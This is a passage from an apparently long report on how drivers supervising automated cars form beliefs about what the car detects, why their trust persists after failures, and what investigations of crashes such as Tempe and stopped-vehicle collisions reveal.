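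Viewers expected the bus to give way in about two thirds of the encounters, and more often for pedestrians than for cyclists. When they were wrong, they tended to expect the bus not to give way when it did. That is the safer mistake for someone about to step into the road. A supervising driver who made the same mistake would take over more often than she needed to, which is also usually safe, but not when the car is braking for something beyond the reach of her headlights. The result doesn't show whether viewers thought the bus would fail to detect anyone, because they judged whether it would give way, and a bus can detect a cyclist and still not stop.

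Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) studied a problem closer to the supervising driver's. In an online survey, they showed 100 people normal road images and images of two attacks in which someone tampers with objects in the scene to make the car's AI fail. The study examined whether participants could detect the attacks, how they expected the car to drive next, and what information they wanted in order to take over safely. But deliberate tampering is a special case, and people who can spot it might not be able to predict when a car will fail to see an ordinary truck.

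There seems to be no established measure of how well people predict what a car will fail to detect in ordinary scenes. Measuring this would require showing viewers recordings from a particular car and asking them what it would miss before they saw what it did. The car would have to miss something in only a small proportion of the clips, because viewers who expected a failure in every clip would start with the same advantage as Zhou and Firestone's participants.

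## What do drivers believe about their cars, and does experience correct them?

Researchers have also asked drivers what they think their own cars can do. These beliefs determine which roads a driver uses the automation on and how closely she watches it. The evidence suggests that experience corrects beliefs about what the car does every day but has little effect on beliefs about what it does rarely, so even people who have owned their cars for years may be wrong about the rare behavior.

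### Owners' theories of what the car sees

For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Yehuda Perry and Tawfiq Ammari interviewed 16 drivers in the United States who had owned a car with driver assistance for at least six months. The drivers had worked out folk theories, which are their own informal explanations of what the car did.

One Tesla owner thought that the people and vehicles on busy city streets overwhelmed his car. He said "it senses everything" and then won't move. But a typical detector does much the same calculations for an empty road as for a crowded one, so crowds don't overload it. The car may well stop on a crowded street for a different reason, which is that more people are half hidden behind one another and the planner may find no path that avoids them all. The owner's prediction is right, but his explanation is wrong and would mislead him on an empty motorway, where he would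 expect the car to have plenty of capacity to spare for detecting a stopped truck.

A Polestar driver concluded the opposite after long drives through Montana and North Dakota. He thought the system needs enough traffic around it to keep going, because a machine-learning device needs constant input to adjust. But the network in a car like his has normally finished learning before the drive, and it still receives input on an empty road. Faint lane markings on remote roads could have caused what he noticed.

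Two Tesla owners had theories about which objects the car recognises. One had seen his car swerve round a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. The other said the car would not avoid anything that didn't look like a cone. Perry and Ammari interpret these theories as a belief that the car compares what it sees with a library of known objects. This is fairly close to how a detector with a fixed list of labels works, although the detector stores no pictures to compare. The belief gives an owner good reason to worry about a box in the road. Its main weakness is that it could also make the owner feel safe about a truck, when the detector can miss objects on its list too. The belief also fits less well with newer networks that map occupied space.

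Another owner believed the car could extend a driver's senses, for instance by detecting pedestrians he couldn't see as he pulled out of his driveway. This is plausible for a car with cameras on several sides, though cameras can't see through a hedge.

The most useful theories were narrower. One owner noticed that his car tried to stop just before the top of a hill, and reasoned that it couldn't detect any road beyond. A person assumes that the road continues. Another owner's car followed a painted line that ran under a concrete barrier at a construction site, so he now takes over whenever he sees a line run under a barrier. He can use this rule without knowing anything about neural networks, because it links something he can see in advance to one particular error.

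Most attempts to explain phantom braking failed. One owner suspected overpass shadows, much like the drivers who complained to NHTSA about shadows on sunny roads. Another wondered whether an optical illusion made the camera detect a hole in the road, but admitted he hadn't figured out "the latest bout".

Interviews like these can show what kinds of theory drivers have, but not how common each one is. Thirteen of the 16 drivers were men and 12 drove Teslas. Perry and Ammari recruited them through social media, a website for research volunteers and flyers at charging stations, which probably attracted enthusiasts. Ten of the Tesla owners had "FSD Beta", a name Tesla dropped in 2024, so many of their theories probably concern older software. The study also relied on drivers' memories and did not test whether those with better theories predicted their cars' behavior more accurately.

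### Separating knowledge from optimism

Surveys can reach more people, but a count of correct answers can be misleading. Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers’ Mental Model*, gave 287 car owners in China 49 statements about what driver assistance can and cannot do. Of the statements, 34 described functions or limits that exist and 15 described ones that don't, so someone who knew nothing could have scored 69 per cent by agreeing with every statement.

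Huang and colleagues therefore used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The calculation starts with the hit rate, H, which is the share of true statements that a person agrees with, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of false statements that the person agrees with. A function called z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are

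d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who can't tell true statements from false ones, and it rises with knowledge. Bias, c, is negative for someone who leans towards yes and positive for someone who leans towards no. (The paper prints both formulas with the signs reversed, but it interprets the results in the usual way.)

Suppose we describe many situations to the driver on the motorway and ask her whether her car can handle each one. She says it can in 90 per cent of the situations it handles and in 60 per cent of those it doesn't. The z values are 1.28 and 0.25, so d′ is about 1.0 and c is about −0.8. She has some knowledge of what the car can handle, but she is strongly biased towards saying that it can.

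If she lost this bias towards saying yes but knew no more than before, she would say yes in about 70 per cent of the situations the car handles and 30 per cent of those it doesn't. She would wrongly trust the car in about half as many dangerous situations, but she would doubt it in 30 per cent of the situations it handles, instead of 10 per cent. To make fewer errors of both kinds, she would need to know more about what the car can handle.

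The owners in the survey did much worse than this, although their questions were different. They judged whether the system had particular functions and limits, such as whether it can keep the car in the centre of its lane or may struggle in construction zones. They answered on a six-point scale, and the calculation gave partial credit for partial agreement. Average sensitivity was between 0.2 and 0.4 for all four groups of statements, and average bias was between −0.8 and −1.1.

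For adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, the averages were 0.4 and −1.1. Someone with those scores would agree with about 90 per cent of the true statements and 82 per cent of the false ones.

Some of this lean may come from the survey, since people tend to agree with statements. The owners also leaned towards agreeing that limits exist (−0.8), which is hard to explain as optimism about the car. The 15 false statements were spread over four topics, so each person's false-alarm rate for a topic is a rough estimate.

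People who had used driver assistance for longer, or used it more often, were no better at telling true statements from false ones about adaptive cruise control, newer functions or limits. On lane centring, people who had owned their car for a year or more scored 0.35 lower than newer owners on sensitivity, the measure of this ability. They were also more inclined to believe in newer functions, such as automatic lane changing. Huang and colleagues suggest that failures are too rare to correct a driver's first impression, while everyday reliability reinforces it.

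That explanation is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. It compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they gained experience, and early buyers may differ from later ones. The sample included only 25 women, and the researchers recruited participants through online groups for car owners. Owners who had used the newer kind of assistance for at least six months were also more inclined to agree that limits exist, which wouldn't be expected if drivers simply became more optimistic with experience.

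Owners who trusted the system more were more inclined to believe that it had a given function (bias), but they were no better or worse at telling which functions it actually had (sensitivity). A driver's trust in her car is therefore poor evidence that she understands it.

Experience teaches drivers the basics. Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026), in *I don’t know if I use it*, reanalysed a survey of 838 drivers, about 6 per cent of whom did not know whether they used adaptive cruise control. People who drove less than 5,000 kilometres a year were 1.6 times as common in this group as in the whole sample. Mohammad and colleagues suggest these people have had fewer chances to learn by trial and error. Anyone who uses adaptive cruise control regularly will soon notice that it keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, because it does so on every trip in traffic.

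### What drivers believe before they start

Drivers also bring existing beliefs to automated cars. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) combined four earlier studies to find out where these beliefs come from. One was an online survey of more than 2,000 drivers in Germany, Spain, China and the United States. Another collected data from 132 cars in Gothenburg over seven months, followed by interviews with 12 drivers. The other two were experiments on public roads, with 20 people near San Francisco and 16 in Gothenburg. In both experiments, a hidden person did some of the driving that participants thought was advanced automation.

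The participants' expectations came from earlier cars, the news, friends and the brand's reputation. One person in Gothenburg had read about the more advanced system, believed it worked well in the city and was keen to try it there, although the researchers had built that system just for the experiment. Another thought that a driver who trusted the car could use the system almost anywhere. Survey respondents often used their own cars' systems in conditions the makers had not designed them for.

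Novakazi describes a mental model as a picture that stays the same until the driver learns something new. Each drive confirms it while the car behaves as expected, and a new situation may lead the driver to revise it. This account comes mainly from what drivers said and did during the studies, and it does not measure how quickly their beliefs change. The two experiments also could not show whether people learn from a network's errors, because a hidden human was driving, and a human doesn't make the same errors as a network.

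Giving people accurate information beforehand does not solve the problem. The 16 people in Gothenburg had received written information about both systems, then a detailed briefing in the car that covered the systems' limits. Novakazi and colleagues still traced the participants' misuse of the automation largely to preconceptions.

Drivers can also forget what they knew about their cars. Beggiato, Krems and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed drivers as they learned to use adaptive cruise control over repeated drives on real roads. Limits that the drivers knew about at the start but never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models. A driver may read in the manual that her car can fail in fog, then forget it after hundreds of trips without fog. Courses and manuals therefore have to help drivers remember these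 limits as well as teach them.

### What a thousand drives can teach

Drivers learn little from experience about how their cars perform in rare conditions. Suppose one drive in 500 is in thick fog and the car makes a serious error on a fifth of those. It then fails in fog on one drive in 2,500, or 0.04 per cent. The chance that a driver sees no such failure in *n* drives is 0.9996^*n*.

| Drives | Average number in thick fog | Drivers who have seen no failure in fog |
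|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 2% |

At two drives a day, a driver reaches 1,000 drives in about 16 months. By then, two in three drivers have never seen the car fail in fog, although it fails on one in five foggy drives. After 5,000 drives, which take almost seven years, most drivers have seen at least one failure.

Drivers who have seen no failure can reasonably think well of the car. A driver with 1,000 successful drives can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 1,000 drives like the ones she has made. But she would be wrong to apply this figure to fog, where the true rate is 200 in 1,000. Only about two of her drives were in fog, so she can learn almost nothing from them about that rate. Even if the car failed on 78 per cent of foggy drives, there would be a 5 per cent chance of two successes in a row.

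A cautious driver may learn even less. If she always switches the automation off in fog, she is safer but never finds out how it performs there, so she can't tell whether the maker has since fixed a limit. If she leaves it on but brakes whenever a dark shape appears ahead, she won't know whether the car was about to brake too.

Experience corrects drivers' beliefs better when it includes failures. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers who met rare, difficult situations in a simulator had better mental models of adaptive cruise control. A simulator can expose drivers to years' worth of fog in an afternoon, but it can only prepare them for conditions that someone already knows are a problem.

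Drivers could also learn from one another. If 1,000 owners each made 1,000 drives, together they would see about 400 failures in fog, enough to reveal a pattern. But none of the people Perry and Ammari interviewed knew whether other owners had met similar problems in similar places. The maker may have records from all its cars, so it could see the pattern long before any individual owner.

### From familiar roads to unfamiliar ones

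A driver has to judge how well her car will handle a new road from how it has handled familiar ones. Suppose it has handled the same motorway commute 500 times. This might be because it can drive on any road with clear lane markings, on any motorway, or only where there is usually another vehicle to follow. Her commute fits all three explanations equally well, so she cannot learn which is right by repeating it. She will find out only on a road where they predict different outcomes, and by then she will already be relying on one of them.

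Novakazi gives the example of an imaginary driver whose system works well on highways. The driver concludes that it needs only clear lane markings, so he also uses it on country roads, where it becomes unstable on sharp bends and may leave the road. The system also keeps a safe distance from moving vehicles but does not respond to stationary objects. After watching it slow down behind other cars many times, the driver might expect it to stop at a red light.

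People do expect automated cars to have limits. *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving* (Metz, Wörle and Neukum, 2024) asked 211 people from a panel of test drivers what they expected of a Level 3 system, which lets the driver stop watching the road. Most did not expect it to work in snow or heavy rain, though most expected it to work in the dark. One driver in Novakazi's studies said he trusted the system more when the road was clearer and the traffic lighter.

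These expectations are sensible, but they seem to reflect what people find difficult, which only roughly predicts where the car fails.

Most people also expect the car to warn them when it reaches a limit. Over 90 per cent of respondents in the survey believed that a Level 3 system would give early warnings. Nearly all agreed that it would ask them to take over if it failed, which Metz and colleagues scored as the correct answer. That answer describes how such a system should work, but it leaves out failures that come without a warning.

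Expecting a warning is more dangerous at Level 2 than at Level 3, because the Level 2 driver is supposed to notice errors herself, and many people can't tell the two levels apart. Metz and colleagues described a Level 2 motorway system to people who had read a general description of Level 3 shortly before, and only 42 per cent recognised that the system was not Level 3.

Some drivers do extend their experience to new conditions sensibly. One of the Tesla owners that Perry and Ammari interviewed knew that his car sometimes braked hard for no reason. In snow, he therefore trusted it less than a human driver, because hard braking on a slippery road could make the car skid. He could work this out without seeing it happen, because he already knew about the braking error and about ice. Drivers can't reason this way about an error they have never seen or heard of.

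### Trust after a failure

When drivers see their car fail, their trust in it falls, but it may soon recover. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested this with 40 people in a driving simulator. Each made three highway drives of about 15 minutes with a Level 3 system. They could watch videos on a tablet, and had been told nothing about the system's limits. Eight times during each drive, they rated their trust in the system on a scale from 1 to 7.

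The first drive took place in sunshine, with a reliable car. The second took place in heavy rain with poor visibility, and the car occasionally swerved slightly within its lane. The experimenters also told participants that half of their payment depended on how well the second drive went, though everyone later received the full amount. People trusted the system less on this drive, watched the road more and took over more often, so they could adjust to a risk that they could see and feel.

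In the third drive, the system failed by swerving strongly into the next lane, early for half of the group and late for the rest. Trust fell at once but later recovered fully. People went back to watching the road less as soon as the failure ended, although Ebinger and colleagues had expected them to keep watching it more closely for some time. The timing of the failure made no difference to trust. The researchers had expected an early failure to damage it more, because people would understand the system less well early on.

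The recovery in trust was reasonable in this experiment, because the car worked properly again and the failure had no cause that participants could have learned to recognise. On a real road, a failure often has a cause that drivers could learn to recognise, such as low sun. It would then make sense for a driver to trust the car less in low sun and as much as before in other conditions. A single rating of overall trust can't show whether she has learned this or has forgotten the failure.

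Drivers can trust the same car to different degrees in different places. One of Perry and Ammari's interviewees said he was always a hundredth of a second away from grabbing the wheel, which was exhausting. But he also said that on the highway "you can sing and dance and eat dinner", as long as you hold the wheel and look down the road. To vary their trust like this, drivers need to know which conditions cause the failures. The simulated failure was also obvious to anyone in the car. If a car fails to detect a truck in the next lane but has no reason to react to it, the driver sees nothing wrong and trusts the car as much as before.

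### When an update changes the car

Even accurate beliefs can become wrong when the maker updates the software. The Tesla owner who worried about snow had also learned that his car jerked whenever it reached the gravel road to his home. He kept pressing a button that sent a recording to Tesla's engineers, and eventually an update improved the car's behaviour there. He guessed that his reports had helped, but nobody told him whether they had. That update only made his caution unnecessary, but an update can also introduce errors in places where a driver has learned to relax.

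In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who make decisions with advice from an AI system and learn from experience when to rely on it. They showed that an update that makes the AI more accurate can make the person and the AI perform worse together, because the AI makes new errors in cases where the person has learned to trust it.

The same could happen in a car. In an invented example, the old software makes a serious mistake at 10 of every 1,000 junctions, always at roundabouts. The driver knows this and takes over at every roundabout, so none of the mistakes causes harm. An update fixes the roundabouts, but the new software makes a mistake at 4 of every 1,000 junctions, all at ordinary crossroads. The driver has learned to relax at crossroads and notices only half of the mistakes in time. The car now makes 60 per cent fewer mistakes, but the number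 she fails to correct has risen from none to two per 1,000 junctions.

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 986 out of 990, or 99.6 per cent, so even an update with a high score can surprise a driver. They also found that ordinary training methods do not reliably produce compatible updates. Developers can improve compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily during training, though this may reduce accuracy.

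A driver can learn from release notes that the car now handles roundabouts better, but the notes can't list new errors that the maker hasn't found. She also makes too few drives between updates to find those errors reliably herself. If she drives twice a day and an update arrives every two months, she makes about 120 drives with each version. Even if all of them go well, she can be 95 per cent confident only that the new version makes a serious error on fewer than about one drive in 40. Much of what she knew about the old version probably still applies, but she can't tell which parts.

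## What happens when a driver expects the car to act and it does not?

A driver who trusts her car will usually wait for it to brake, and it usually does. But a car that has failed to detect a truck looks at first like one that is about to brake, so she may notice the failure too late.

### How long she can afford to wait

Suppose the driver on the motorway is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A car that brakes steadily stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* its braking rate. Comfortable braking at 3 metres per second squared has to start 150 metres before the truck. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road, can start as late as 56 metres before it. The car covers the 94 metres between those points in 3.1 seconds.

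She has to notice that the car isn't braking and also react within that time. If her reaction takes 1.5 seconds, she has 1.6 seconds to notice, and must make up her mind by the time the truck is 101 metres away. If it takes 2.5 seconds, she has only 0.6 seconds to notice. (The first motorway example left her less time mainly because she braked less hard.)

She can hardly tell from the view ahead whether the car has started braking. A truck 2.5 metres wide takes up 1.42 degrees of her view at 101 metres. If the car had been braking since the 150-metre point, the truck would take up 1.36 degrees at the same moment, only 4 per cent less. She would feel the braking, though, and her speed would have dropped to about 90 km/h. Feeling no braking is her best clue that the car has missed the truck, but she would feel the same if the car had detected it and was going to brake later and harder.

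| Car's braking rate (m/s²) | Distance at which it starts | Delay after the 150-metre point | Time left before she must brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 m | 0 s | 3.1 s |
| 4 | 113 m | 1.3 s | 1.9 s |
| 5 | 90 m | 2.0 s | 1.1 s |
| 6 | 75 m | 2.5 s | 0.6 s |

If a driver's car sometimes brakes at 5 metres per second squared, she may wait until a truck ahead is 90 metres away before she concludes something is wrong. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, she would then hit the truck at about 48 km/h. A car that always starts braking at the same comfortable distance is easier to supervise, because any delay is a sign of trouble.

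She will also learn from experience to wait. Suppose the car misses 1 stopped vehicle in 1,000 and brakes late, after the 101-metre point, for another 50. When she reaches that point and the car hasn't braked, the odds are still 50 to 1 that it will. She should brake anyway, because braking unnecessarily is far less harmful than hitting a truck. But each time she waits and the car brakes in time, waiting will seem more sensible.

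### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

Researchers in Sweden created this situation on a test track. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed 76 of the 106 drivers from a study that Victor's team published in 2018. The drivers spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which worked almost perfectly.

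The researchers had told the drivers to keep supervising and to step in whenever necessary. They had given examples of what the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty drivers received this information in classroom training and the other 16 in writing. During the drive, reminders appeared if a driver looked away for too long or too often.

At the end, the drivers came over a crest and could see a stationary object in their lane about 11 seconds ahead, an inflatable car for some and a garbage bag for others. The car in front soon hid the object again, then suddenly changed lanes when the Volvo was about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, from the object. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. At 70 km/h, comfortable braking takes 63 metres, so a car that was going to brake gently should already have started.

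Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Afterwards, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, despite what the researchers had told them.

The timing of the drivers' reactions suggests that many of them were waiting for the car to act. After the event, the researchers asked how far each driver had trusted the automation to handle it. The 46 drivers who reported high trust first showed surprise about 7.6 seconds before reaching the object, and the 26 who reported low trust did so at about 7.3 seconds. But the high-trust drivers typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers.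 All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

Drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who had just crashed may have overstated it to explain what they had done. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association that may not be causal. Even among the 46 drivers who reported high trust, 25 avoided the object.

Drivers may also have chosen to hit the object because they thought it was harmless. That would be more reasonable for the garbage bag than for the inflatable car, yet drivers hit the two at almost the same rate (13 of 46 for the bag and 8 of 30 for the car). Keeping their hands on the wheel did not protect drivers either. Nine of the 30 who were required to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go.

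The setting may have encouraged people to wait. There was no other traffic, and participants knew they were in an experiment with a test leader in the back seat, so some may have assumed someone would prevent a collision. The 28 per cent is the share of drivers who crashed when the car failed to respond, and it does not measure how often supervised cars fail or crash on real roads.

### Too little time or the wrong expectation?

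A later experiment on the same track suggests that the drivers did not simply run out of time, though three seconds is short. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) put 48 Volvo employees through the same scenario with the inflatable car, and none hit it.

Fifteen of these drivers were using adaptive cruise control, which managed their speed but left the steering to them. They received no warning, and the object appeared from behind the car in front, again three seconds before they would have reached it. On average they began steering round it with 2.8 seconds left, and all 15 said they had understood that they needed to act. If 28 per cent of such drivers normally crashed, the chance that none of the 15 would crash would be less than 1 in 100.

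Nobody assigned people to the two studies at random, so the employees may have differed from the earlier drivers in other ways. But the result fits the idea that drivers who are already steering do not expect the car to steer for them, whereas drivers in the earlier experiment, who only held the wheel, could still expect it to.

The other 33 employees used a simulated system that let them read or watch a tablet until it asked them to take over, either 9 or 18 seconds before the object. All of them switched off the automation before the car in front moved aside. However, three of the 16 who got the earlier request took ten seconds or more to switch it off, so a nine-second warning might have come too late for them.

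Pipkorn and colleagues explain why drivers wait using predictive processing, a theory of the brain that *Great expectations* (Engström et al., 2018) applies to driving. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce any mismatch. As a driver approaches a truck, its image grows in her view. If she is driving manually, she brakes when the image grows faster than she expects. If she expects the car to brake, she also expects the image to grow larger before braking starts, so she tolerates more growth before she acts.

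Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2019 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which the vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed to respond and gave no warning. Drivers who had been relying on it braked later than drivers using plain cruise control, which never responds to traffic.

The theory does not by itself explain why some high-trust drivers acted in time and others did not. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that those who avoided the object had kept track of the road ahead from moment to moment, while those who crashed had monitored the drive only in a general way. An earlier analysis is consistent with this, since about 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the road when they needed to act, but perhaps they needed time to start predicting what would happen on it again.

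### When drivers know that failures are coming

Experiments in which people expect the automation to fail show how well they can respond when a failure does not surprise them. For *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues asked 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds to supervise a simulated car on a bend at about 29 km/h. In every trial, the steering developed an error without an alert. Some errors were too small to matter within the trial, while the worst would have taken the car out of its lane in 2.2 seconds. Each person did 192 trials and took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

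Drivers took over later when they had more time before the car left its lane. On the line that Mole and colleagues fitted to the data, drivers took over after about 1.1 seconds when they had 2.2 seconds available, and after about 2.7 seconds when they had 4.7. For every extra second available, they waited about 0.64 seconds longer and kept the other 0.36 seconds as a safety margin. One explanation is that drivers add up small signs of trouble and act only when they have seen enough.

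Reaction times also varied widely from one trial to the next. Differences among the same person's responses made up about 61 per cent of the variation the model predicted, and differences between people made up about 35 per cent. A driver who reacts quickly to one failure may therefore react slowly to a similar one later.

In half of the trials, drivers also had to listen for particular letters in a stream of spoken letters. They could keep their eyes on the road, but in these trials they took over with about 0.1 seconds less left before reaching the edge of the lane, and for a given margin they steered about 12 per cent less sharply. These effects are small, but they show that a driver can be distracted while looking straight ahead.

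People rarely left the road in the simulator, but Mole and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen if a car stopped turning on a real bend. In their examples, the car would leave its lane in 2.7 seconds on a motorway bend at 70 mph (113 km/h) and in 1.6 seconds on a rural bend at 60 mph (97 km/h). Other research suggests that people take about a second longer to respond when they don't expect to have to take over. With that delay, the model predicts that the car would leave its lane in more than three quarters of such failures.

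That prediction assumes that an unprepared driver behaves the same way as a prepared one, only a second later, and nobody tested that assumption here. A steering failure is also easier to notice than a failure to brake, because the car visibly drifts towards the edge of the road.

### Crashes into stopped vehicles

Real crashes of this kind led to one of the largest recalls of driver assistance in the United States. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. According to Digital Trends, the investigation covered about 765,000 cars and started with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. In June 2022 the agency reported that, where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, long enough for a car moving at 30 metres per second to travel 240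 metres.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, very few of which had crashed, because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks and allowed the car to suspend Autosteer, its automatic steering, for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, after finding crashes in cars that already had it.

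The NTSB investigated two similar crashes from early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars on highways at night. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The crash in San Antonio killed one person and the crash in Philadelphia killed two. In January 2025, NHTSA reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, to avoid braking for false detections. A driver who did not know this and had only seen the car follow moving traffic might wait for it to brake for a stopped vehicle at such speeds.

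On 13 October 2026, the California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, with flares and cones while officers investigated a fatal crash, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. A Tesla drove into the closure at freeway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* adds that several emergency vehicles at the scene had their lights flashing.

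The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he was asleep and that Full Self-Driving was on. His statement is the main evidence for both claims. The highway patrol has not said whether the system was on throughout, and Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026) notes that police did not say whether the car gave any alerts or what technical data they had collected. The car's records could show whether the system was on and whether it detected the cones or the patrol car.

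### Looking away, asleep or waiting

Reports of these crashes often describe the driver as relying too much on the car. That could describe a driver who was looking at a phone, asleep, or watching the road and expecting the car to brake. These drivers need different kinds of help. An alert might make a distracted driver look up or wake a sleeping one, but a system that checks only whether drivers' eyes are on the road would have detected little wrong with the drivers on the Swedish test track in the last seconds before they crashed.

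In some crashes the driver was clearly not watching. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked vehicle in Florida after its driver reached for a phone he had dropped. Digital Trends reports that a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible in 2025, and that a judge later upheld the verdict of about $243 million. In June 2024, a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fullerton, California. The driver said he had been on his phone with the car in "self-drive" mode, though police did not confirm which system, if any, was on.

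*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in Australia in which people travelled about six kilometres with or without automation. Those with automation rated their awareness of the situation higher, but travelled further before they reacted to hazards. They were slower to react both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicators on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a sign. A driver using automation may therefore sincerely report that she was paying attention when she was paying less than usual.

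*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* also concludes that drivers tend to pay less attention than partial automation requires. In ten-minute simulated drives, it inferred attention from where people looked and what they later recognised. Neither study can distinguish a driver who looked away from one who saw the hazard and waited for the car to deal with it.

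Sleep is a separate cause because a sleeping driver cannot judge whether the car has seen anything. The Fairfield case is an example if the driver's account is true. A tired person may be more willing to keep driving if he expects the car to cope, but that expectation can't affect how he reacts to a patrol car he never sees.

The best evidence that drivers wrongly expect the car to act comes from the test track, where cameras recorded drivers' eyes and researchers asked them what they had expected. Evidence from real roads is much weaker. Digital Trends describes a driver who said that Full Self-Driving failed to slow down for a moving train at a crossing in fog, and who swerved only at the last moment. He may have been waiting for the car to brake, but the fog could also have hidden the train from him until it was close.

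Even a thorough crash investigation can fail to establish the cause. In 2016, a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car failed to respond to a truck crossing its path. Downes reports that the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes in which Autopilot was active. Downes also reports that George Nasser, who led the Macquarie study, attributes the driver's failure to intervene to an incomplete understanding of the system's limits. Nasser may be right, but the data on the driver's hands do not show where he was looking or what he expected the car to do.

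Public crash records contain even less of this information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three further deaths in crashes where a Tesla system was listed as engaged, and note that the redacted federal records reveal little to the public. Video of the driver's face and the times when the driver first touched the wheel or a pedal could distinguish a driver who was asleep from one who looked away or one who watched but reacted late. This evidence could not show why a driver who was watching reacted late. Investigators would have to ask her, and after hitting a stopped vehicle she may not accurately remember what she had expected.

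## Do safety drivers and remote operators predict the car better?

Companies that test or run automated cars can prepare their staff far better than most owners can prepare themselves. According to the NTSB's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber was then giving its safety drivers at least three weeks of training. Trainees learned the system's limits, practised on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and then drove on public roads with a mentor. On the job, they used a tablet to flag odd behaviour by the car, so Uber could look for patterns across its whole fleet, whereas an owner usually has only her own drives to learn from.

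A remote assistant learns from the car's request for help where the software is uncertain, while a supervising driver usually has to guess. But the assistant sees only what the car's cameras send and can't feel the car slow down. The assistant may also join after the situation has begun, whereas someone in the driver's seat could have watched it develop.

Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much these advantages help, because the cases that reach the public are mostly failures.

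### The crash in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had labelled her and what path it had predicted she would take.

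| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
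| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The radar detected the woman in good time, when the car was still about 107 metres away, but problems began when the software labelled her. The software forecast an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For example, the goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to follow that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and treated the object as new. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay still.

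The woman was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but the software kept forecasting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the software to forecast that people would cross outside a crosswalk. It could forecast such a crossing only if it kept the label long enough to use her measured speed.

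With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. With 1.2 seconds left, she was fully in the car's path and there was no room to steer around her. Stopping in time now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, which Uber's design treated as an emergency. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

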